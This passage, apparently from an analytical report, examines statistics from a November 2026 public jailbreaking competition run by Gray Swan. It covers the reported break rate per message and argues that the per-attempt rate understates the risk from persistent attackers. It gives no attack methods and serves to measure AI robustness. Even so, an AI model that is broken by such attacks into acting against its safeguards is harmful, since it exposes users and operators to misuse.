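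The tracker uses a clearer unit for its public competition of November 2026, which counts each participant's message as an attempt. The competition recorded 157,308 breaks in 5.7 million messages, or 2.8%. This rate isn't comparable with the 3.2% from the competition earlier that year, because that competition counted whole chats.

The competition also shows that the success rate per attempt is a poor predictor of whether a person will succeed. The 4,508 participants sent an average of about 1,260 messages each. If every message had an independent 2.8% chance of causing a break, anyone who sent 100 would have had a 94% chance of at least one break. Only 1,179 participants, or 26%, had one. Many of the others probably sent few messages, and some may have lacked the skill to succeed however long they tried. Gray Swan could describe the risk from persistent attackers by publishing the share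 of participants who succeeded after 10, 100 and 1,000 messages, with everyone who gave up included in the total.
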